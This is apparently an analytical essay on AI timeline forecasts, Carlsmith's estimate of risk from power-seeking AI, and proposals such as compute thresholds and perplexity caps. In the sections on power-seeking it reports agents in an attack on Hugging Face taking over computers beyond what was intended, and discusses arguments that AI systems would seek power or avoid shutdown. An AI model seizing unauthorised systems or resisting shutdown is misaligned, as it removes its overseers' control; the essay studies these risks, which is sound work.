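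titotal argued that the model's conclusion therefore came mostly from its builders' belief that progress would speed up, and only slightly from what AI could already do. The critique also showed that a graph the team had circulated didn't match the model. Finding these faults took skill with curves and code but very little knowledge of AI. Deciding whether progress really would speed up was another matter, and faults in the model couldn't settle it.

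In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, defends its general approach but says that some of the critique's points were useful in building the next version. It released that version, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, in December 2025. The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less in the meantime. The group kept revising its dates in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* and later posts.

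| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for human-level AI, with later medians |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives an even chance that AI can replace a company's whole research staff before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect AI that can replace the research staff in 2027 |

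### Scoring 2025

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace in their own scenario. At that rate, something forecast to take two years would take about three. They later raised the estimate to 75 per cent. They had expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above their forecast of $18 billion. In the scenario, China's government combines its companies' AI research by mid-2026, but there has been no public sign of this.

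The 65 per cent figure is less certain than it sounds. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75 per cent, and progress on time horizons was either on schedule or a third slower, depending on whether one uses the model or the mistaken graph. Still, the pair published a spreadsheet of every item and chose the less flattering average.

In a broader test, the AI Digest, an educational website, ran a survey around the start of 2025 that asked people to predict where AI would be by the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 entries in a post written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most entrants said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the entrants expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

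| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
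| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five test-score forecasts were almost exactly right, and even the worst was roughly right. Revenue was nearly double the forecast. The entrants also had trouble with questions about OpenAI's risk ratings. Their median forecasts were a 60 per cent chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for AI autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. It raised all three, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent each time, though three questions are too few to show much.

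These forecasts are medians of several hundred answers, and combining forecasts improves accuracy, as the disease contests showed. Epoch AI also doesn't compare them with a simple rule, such as extending each trend. Simple rules matched the best forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

### What the experts expected

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes leading AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines human-level AI strictly, as AI that beats nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, on at least 90 per cent of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert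 expected most of the panel to agree that it had happened by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. Both groups gave a 20 per cent chance that it wouldn't happen this century, so their answers imply only about a 40 per cent chance by those dates.

The panel was too cautious on the first question to be tested. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best AI could complete tasks of an hour and a half with 80 per cent reliability. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

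Surveys of AI researchers have produced similar dates. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. For automating every occupation, the corresponding date was 2116. The gap of nearly 70 years between answers to such similar questions suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Grace and colleagues caution that their participants are experts in AI but are not known to be unusually skilled at forecasting.

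Cotra's original median of 2052 is almost the same as the date the experts gave six years later, although the definitions differ. The people now known for expecting AI soon moved to earlier dates as the evidence came in. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

### The surprise of November 2026

Davidson's loop was stronger in its first direct test than most of the generalists had expected. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used confidential data from the company to estimate that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research explained perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

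Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this implies for individual researchers. She now works at METR but had no part in the report. Improvement comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so if better algorithms alone are to double the overall pace, they have to advance perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, then

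pace of discovery = √(labour × computing for experiments).

If labour and computing matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery with the same computers takes nine times the labour. Cotra therefore starts from a factor of between four and nine, then raises it to about ten because ideas have been getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimated twelve. The match is encouraging, but people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and treating labour and computing as equally important is a convenient simplification.

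Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI had sped up research progress inside one company by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Earlier in the year they had thought the world was running behind the scenario, but they based that view on an average of test scores, revenue and other measures. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November.

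The December 2025 model, which was partly a response to sound criticism, turned out to be too pessimistic about the factor that had most delayed its dates. That doesn't vindicate the original model, because its curve was as arbitrary as titotal said, and a bad argument can still lead to a date that later looks reasonable.

Other informed outsiders were surprised too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's own team had not expected a large acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, says he was not surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying so for months. Anthropic itself had predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027, a forecast that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by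 early 2027?* judged unlikely. The insiders had a commercial interest in making such claims, but they could also see measurements that outsiders could not.

### Skill, attention or a view that happened to fit

Anyone who has always expected AI soon will look skilful when progress is fast. Yudkowsky may be an example. He was right to expect AI before the 2050s, but he mainly expected it to come from a new approach that hasn't appeared. A prior view could also have affected Cotra's report. According to Astral Codex Ten, several smaller errors in the report all pushed its date later. That could be bad luck, or much earlier dates may have seemed hard to believe in 2020.

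A prior belief that advanced AI will arrive early can't explain all of the record for 2025, because the errors went both ways. The AI Digest's entrants forecast too high on software bugs and public concern, and too low on hacking, computer use and revenue. Those who expected machines to surpass people after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, but chance could easily explain the difference. As in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-term accuracy gave no reason to prefer one long-run view over another.

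Closer attention to AI progress seems the best explanation for the good results. Cotra came third of 421 entrants, five years after she had guessed badly about algorithms, and she had spent much of that time studying AI progress. One contest isn't enough to separate the effect of attention from talent or luck. But the AI Futures Project keeps score, publishes its mistakes and changes its dates in both directions, and these habits were associated with accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. By contrast, many AI researchers who answer a survey have probably never worked out a date before. Their training helps them judge whether a method will work, but it doesn't require them to follow time horizons or company revenues.

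Even attentive readers can't assess most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The redacted evidence includes METR's grounds for thinking that AI caused the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues call the report the biggest single reason for their new forecast, so readers can't fully check that forecast either. The outcome will be easier to judge, because AI either will or won't be able to replace a leading company's research staff by the end of 2027. But the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and Lifland and colleagues are urging the companies to slow down. If they succeed, the date could pass without showing whether the forecast was right.

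## A philosopher's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI

People who estimate the risk that AI will permanently take power away from humanity have to rely on argument, because nobody can check the answer in time to be useful. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are different, since anyone will be able to check them within a few years. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the best-known step-by-step argument about the risk while working at Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra wrote her report on timelines. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he divides the danger into six premises, gives each a probability and multiplies them to get about 5 per cent by 2070.

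### Six premises

The report is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Knowledge it mostly calls for |
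|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build such systems at an affordable price | 65% | Machine learning, the cost of computing |
| 2. They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Economics, machine learning |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that will, but that still look worth using | 40% | Machine learning, conceptual analysis |
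| 4. Some systems in use will seek power this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | How companies, regulators and governments behave |
| 5. The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Institutions, security, military affairs |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | Ethics |

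0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 per cent.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 per cent. He added a note to the report but didn't say which premises had changed, so readers can't trace the new figure back to its premises as they can the original.

The third premise is a good example of what a philosopher can add to the common claim that it will be hard to give AI the goals its designers intend. That difficulty isn't dangerous by itself, because nobody would want to use a system that was obviously bad. The premise therefore compares how hard it is to build a system with the intended goals with how hard it is to build one that has bad goals but still seems worth using. Carlsmith also distinguishes a system that would never seek power in any situation from one that won't do so in the situations it will actually meet. He expects the first to be very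 hard to build but is much less sure about the second, which is why he gives the premise only 40 per cent.

Such conceptual care doesn't produce the 40 per cent or any of the other numbers. For the first premise, Carlsmith relied on his colleagues' research, expert opinion and his own judgment. He admits he hadn't thought very much about the sixth. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. He also worried that the whole picture was "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discussed it with were already concerned about AI.

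### The reviewers' numbers

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities and published twelve sets. The overall estimates ran from 0.00002 per cent, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77 per cent, by Nate Soares of MIRI, with a median just under 3 per cent. Four of the twelve reviewers were academic philosophers, who gave 12, 3.5, 2 and 0.00002 per cent. If training in formal reasoning were enough to settle the numbers, their estimates should have been much closer together.

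Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters. Twenty-one of them scored the premises separately in 2022, then discussed the questions as a group with some others and revised their answers until May 2023. Good Judgment classed ten of the original 21 as experts on AI. The median first estimate of the overall risk was about 0.15 per cent among those ten and a little under 0.5 per cent among the rest. Both groups included people at or near zero and people above 10 per cent, so the experts on AI didn't agree with each other either.

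| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
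| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

The premises make it much easier to see what people disagree about. Multiplying the first four gives a 13.5 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster on Carlsmith's figures and 10.4 per cent on the superforecasters', so they nearly agree up to that point. They disagree about what would happen after such a disaster. Part of that disagreement is about values, because the sixth premise concerns how bad it would be for humans to lose control, and a good record of predicting elections is no evidence of skill at judging that. Carlsmith moved somewhat towards the superforecasters' total, and gave this as one reason for not moving far.

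Thorstad's overall estimate is over 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. The third premise accounts for a factor of 400 and the fifth for a factor of 80, which multiply to 32,000. A reader deciding between the two estimates can concentrate on those two premises.

### Too many steps

Soares and Kokotajlo objected that dividing a claim into many steps makes it look less likely than it is, a mistake Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. One way this could happen is that people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. A reader commenting on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* points out that ten extra steps at 99 per cent each lower the total by about a tenth. If somebody caps six steps at 90 per cent out of modesty, the product is 53 per cent, even if all six are certain.

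The other is that people forget to assume the earlier steps when they judge the later ones. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three bad events has a 90 per cent chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each event on its own then has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5 per cent. But once the first event has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second has an 82 per cent chance, and after that the third has an 89 per cent chance. The correct total is

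0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 36.5 per cent,

which is almost three times as high.

Some of the superforecasters' answers suggest that this is a real problem. One gave probabilities that multiply to 0.4 per cent but put the overall risk at 15 per cent. For another, the product was 0.007 per cent and the overall estimate was 5 per cent. Either they didn't assume the earlier premises when estimating the later ones, or they were thinking of catastrophes that don't require all six.

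Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The report is framed around what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and he thinks this may bias everyone's estimates downwards. He would rather ask what has to go right for humanity to reach a point where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

Carlsmith had anticipated much of this objection. He replies that a single overall guess can hide the fact that several things have to happen. He also tried a version with only three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. That is a weak test, as he partly admits, because he was already used to the six premises and was trying to keep his figures consistent. The objection is a good reason to think that many of the reviewers' products are too low, but it doesn't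 show by how much, so it can't justify a figure such as Kokotajlo's 65 per cent.

### One assumption behind several premises

The opposite worry is that the six premises provide less support than they seem to, because the third and fourth both depend on *instrumental convergence*. This is the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares these agents to drivers, who have different destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel. On this view, indifference to people is enough to make an AI dangerous.

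Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people tend to run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. Many are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Carlsmith's argument needs something like the third claim, but most defenders of instrumental convergence argue only for the first. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He accepts that training sometimes produces the wrong goals. For example, one program that learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he thinks such examples depend on very simple systems. When he told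 GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Carlsmith can reply that he needs a weaker claim than the third, because his fourth premise requires only that *some* systems in use seek power. Most could be as scrupulous as Thorstad. That reply works for the fourth premise but helps less with the fifth, which requires the power-seeking systems to overcome everyone else, including well-behaved AI. Carlsmith also allows that a system might seek power in unintended ways and still be unwilling to harm people directly. The GPT-4o conversation is weak evidence for Thorstad, though, because a chatbot's opinion of a crime doesn't reliably predict what an agent will do in the middle of a long task. The attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents took part, is better evidence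 of how agents behave during such tasks.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the idea with a theorem in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is being switched off. Being switched off gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the possible ways to arrange the rewards among the states. So for most arrangements, the best plan is to avoid being switched off.

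Thorstad shows how little follows from this by adding Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. Once the agent enters, it can never leave. Dreamland has more states than the alternatives, so by the same theorem most arrangements favour going there. If the theorem predicts behaviour, designers can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. But if a clever agent would see that all those states are much the same, counting states doesn't predict behaviour, so it doesn't show that agents will resist being switched off.

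He also points out that nobody picks an AI's values at random. A person who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her learned her values, so it isn't luck that she avoided all the other possible preferences. The best reply, from machine learning, is that although training doesn't pick values at random, it rewards whatever scores well, which may not be what the designers wanted. How much the two differ in a very capable system is an empirical question that the theorem can't settle.

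Thorstad's criticisms show that nobody has proved the strong claim. They don't justify his figure of 0.1 per cent for the third premise, since an unproven claim may still be true.

### Eight weeks of argument

If the disagreement came from misunderstandings, a long discussion should have reduced it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The worried group were all domain experts, suggested by Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Over eight weeks both groups read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80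 hours and the median worried participant 31.

The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited events outside the project, saying that politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so it excluded a future in which humanity is comfortable but powerless, which Carlsmith would call a catastrophe.

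Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. A person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold after learning the answer, weighted by the probability of each answer. For example, somebody whose estimate is 25 per cent might give an event a one-in-five chance and expect to lower their estimate to 6.2 per cent if it happened. They would then have to raise it to 29.7 per cent if it didn't, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. One of the best questions for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

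Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that ignorance of those arguments was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. They found deeper differences of outlook. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the worried. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

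Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everybody. Nobody can look such facts up, so people fall back on their general outlook. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how firmly most people hold their views. The lack of movement isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, many of whom had new experiments to argue about. About 34 per cent reported a change of belief, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

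### The premises that evidence can reach

Nobody, then, has a track record that qualifies them to estimate the overall probability. A philosopher is worth hearing on whether the conclusion follows, whether two people mean the same thing by "power", and what accepting certain probabilities commits someone to. For the probabilities themselves, it makes more sense to ask different people about different premises, and to pay more attention to Carlsmith's range of 1 to 40 per cent than to his estimate of 5 per cent. Some decisions may not need anything more precise. One of the sceptics in the collaboration thought that a 1 per cent chance of most people dying called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

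By late 2026, events had begun to test the first two premises. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July that 17 AI entries ranked above superforecasters on its preliminary table for questions built from datasets, and the *AI 2027* forecasters' dates are now decades earlier than 2070. Carlsmith's 65 per cent by 2070 now looks too low. Companies are also plainly eager to build systems that plan and act for themselves, as OpenAI's large-scale tests of agents show. But even if both premises were certain, the total would be only

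0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9 per cent.

However, the probabilities of the other premises may change too. One of Carlsmith's reasons for hope about the third was that 50 years is a long time to make progress, but there may be much less time than that.

The attack on Hugging Face is mixed evidence about the third and fourth premises. Agents that a company had good commercial reasons to build took over computers that nobody had meant them to control. But the damage was far less than a trillion dollars, and OpenAI's tests using the instructions and software of its public chatbot suggest that ordinary precautions can help a lot. Carlsmith expected warnings of this kind, and one of his main reasons for doubting the fourth premise was that people might respond to them well, but OpenAI's staff did not stop the test after the first alarm.

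Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ most on the fifth premise, for which no comparable evidence exists. But the sceptics said in 2023 that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds more than theory could, and asking the same 22 people again would test this prediction.

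## Skills that AI governance proposals require

People who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about what governments and companies should do. A proposal for controlling AI rests on claims about machine learning, law, economics and politics, though it usually reads as a single recommendation. Splitting the proposal into those claims makes it easier to see what someone would need to know to check each one.

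### Counting operations

Some laws decide whether a model needs extra scrutiny based on how much computing was used to train it. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (additions and multiplications) poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. In California's SB 53, passed in 2025, the threshold is 10²⁶ operations.

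For an ordinary language model, a good estimate takes one line:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and tokens are the words and parts of words it learns from. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out a correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs

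6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is just under the EU line. Two trillion more tokens would put it over.

This calculation is simple, but choosing the inputs takes some knowledge of machine learning. Many recent models use only a small part of the network for each token, and only that part counts in the calculation. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token would need 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations for the same text, half as many as the first model, although it is ten times the size.

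The sum also leaves out the computing a model does after training. The 100-billion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to write one token. If it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning rather than 1,000 before it answers, it uses a hundred times as much computing and may give a much better answer, but its training total is the same. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this extra computing could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it. Lawmakers can't easily add this computing to the total, because the total would then depend on how each customer used the model.

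Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation, and get similar abilities with far fewer operations. Or they can fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For the model in the example, that would add at most 9 × 10²² operations and leave it under the threshold.

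*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted" because the relationship between computing and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly. The growth rates in the debate about AI timelines support her view. Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, something that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

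In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend counting the operations used in training as one tool among many, a first filter that picks out models for closer examination. Its practical advantage is that a company can work out the figure before training starts, while testing has to wait until the model exists.

Hooker's objection is much stronger against a law that uses computing as its only test than against one that uses it as a filter. A filter can still take up some of a developer's time with paperwork for a harmless model, but it is worse if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because that model may get no scrutiny at all. Distillation and long reasoning both make this more likely. The EU's lawmakers partly allowed for that risk by letting the European Commission designate models below the threshold. That power is only useful if the Commission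 employs people who can recognise which of those models are dangerous.

Other parts of the proposal have little to do with machine learning. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10²⁶. Whether an agency can supervise 165 models depends on its budget, staff and legal powers. Lawyers also have to define which operations count, a problem that *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines. If a law counted only the first stage of training, a company could move work to a later stage. California's definition closes that gap by including fine-tuning and other later changes to the model.

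### A limit based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limiting what AI can do instead of what goes into it. AI companies would agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The suggested measure, perplexity, came from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI's chief scientist had published eight days earlier.

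A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and its perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between. A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better.

Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The table splits the proposal into the claims it needs.

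| Claim | Skill needed to judge it |
|---|---|
| A model with lower perplexity is more capable | Machine learning |
| Scores from different companies are comparable | Machine learning, measurement |
| Companies can't cheaply make a score look worse than it is | Machine learning, auditing |
| People can tell when safeguards are good enough to move the limit | Machine learning, safety engineering |
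| Companies will respect the limit even if a rival might not | Economics, law, international relations |
| Somebody can check, and can punish a breach | Law, public administration |
| Slower progress is worth what it costs | Economics, ethics, politics |

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The first is that companies measure loss after *pretraining*, when the model has learned to predict text. It therefore doesn't reflect the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and learns from its scores.

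*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) and *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, 2026) give the figures for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's capability scores.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

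A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as the capability of the best models (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same is true of the leading companies' private models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it is, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into the later stages of training.

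The second drawback is that companies could deliberately make the score worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens.

A subtler version would be enough. Suppose a model always gives the correct token an even chance, so its perplexity is 2 and its loss is 0.69. Its developer then alters it so that, for one token in a hundred, it gives the correct answer a chance of only one in a billion. The loss becomes

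0.99 × 0.69 + 0.01 × 20.7 ≈ 0.89.

The 0.20 rise is more than OpenAI's models have recently gained in a year of fast progress. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch the crude tricks by reading the training code and data. They are less sure about a company that changes its training method for reasons that may or may not be honest.

The third drawback Kaplan sees in limiting pretraining is that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models unintended goals. 凤凰网科技 reports evidence from Anthropic that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

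### Who found the flaw

An experienced regulator would have expected companies to try to game a measure based on perplexity. In 2015 American regulators caught Volkswagen using software that cut its cars' emissions only during official tests, which is a good reason to ask how a company might cheat on perplexity. But the measure also leaves out the stage of training at which o3 gained most of its extra ability, and nobody could have found that flaw without knowing how companies train their models.

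But a person didn't have to be a chief scientist to find this objection. Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki's essay lists advances outside pretraining among the proposal's difficulties. The day Pachocki published it, a commenter on Davidmanheim's post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) asked whether the plan would allow unlimited training after pretraining. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same objection four days before Kaplan did, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) on Don't Worry About the Vase. Kaplan's reply added capability scores and Anthropic's loss curve, which no outsider could have supplied.

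Davidmanheim also noticed a problem with comparing perplexity across companies. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a chance of 1 in 16. If the word is a single token, the perplexity is 16. If the company's software splits the word into two tokens, and the model gives each a chance of 1 in 4, the perplexity per token is 4, although the model is no better at predicting the word. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was easy, and it probably is, but a treaty or contract would have to specify the adjustment.

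Technical knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new AI laws assumed models would improve through larger pretraining runs, just as there were signs that this path was ending. OpenAI's figures fit that warning at first, as loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. But Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The figures cover only 13 models, tested on OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the change may partly be an artefact of the measurement. Still, a government that stopped following pretraining in 2025 would probably have regretted it within a year.

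Even a perfect measure wouldn't answer the other questions in the table. As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Larsen and colleagues support the idea if a reasonable third party judges compliance, but Pachocki's essay doesn't name one. A competition lawyer would also ask whether rival companies may legally agree to hold back their products. OpenAI says that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and machine-learning researchers should have no more say in that decision than anyone else.

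### The wording of a bill

A proposal can also go wrong when someone drafts it as law. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. One clause would have overridden some state AI laws. After an outcry from safety advocates, Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

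Airline law shows how much such wording matters. In 1978 Congress barred the states from enforcing laws "relating to" airlines' rates, routes or services. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that this also stopped states from using their consumer-protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. A lawyer who works on conflicts between state and federal law would know to watch for such phrases, but training in machine learning would not teach an engineer to do so.

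Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company's draft bill translated its policy ideas into legislative language. He added that some of the ideas, including those for slowing AI development, were so new that the company didn't yet know whether they could become law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

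The critics also objected to what the bill was meant to do, so better drafting would not have satisfied them. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks this could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now.

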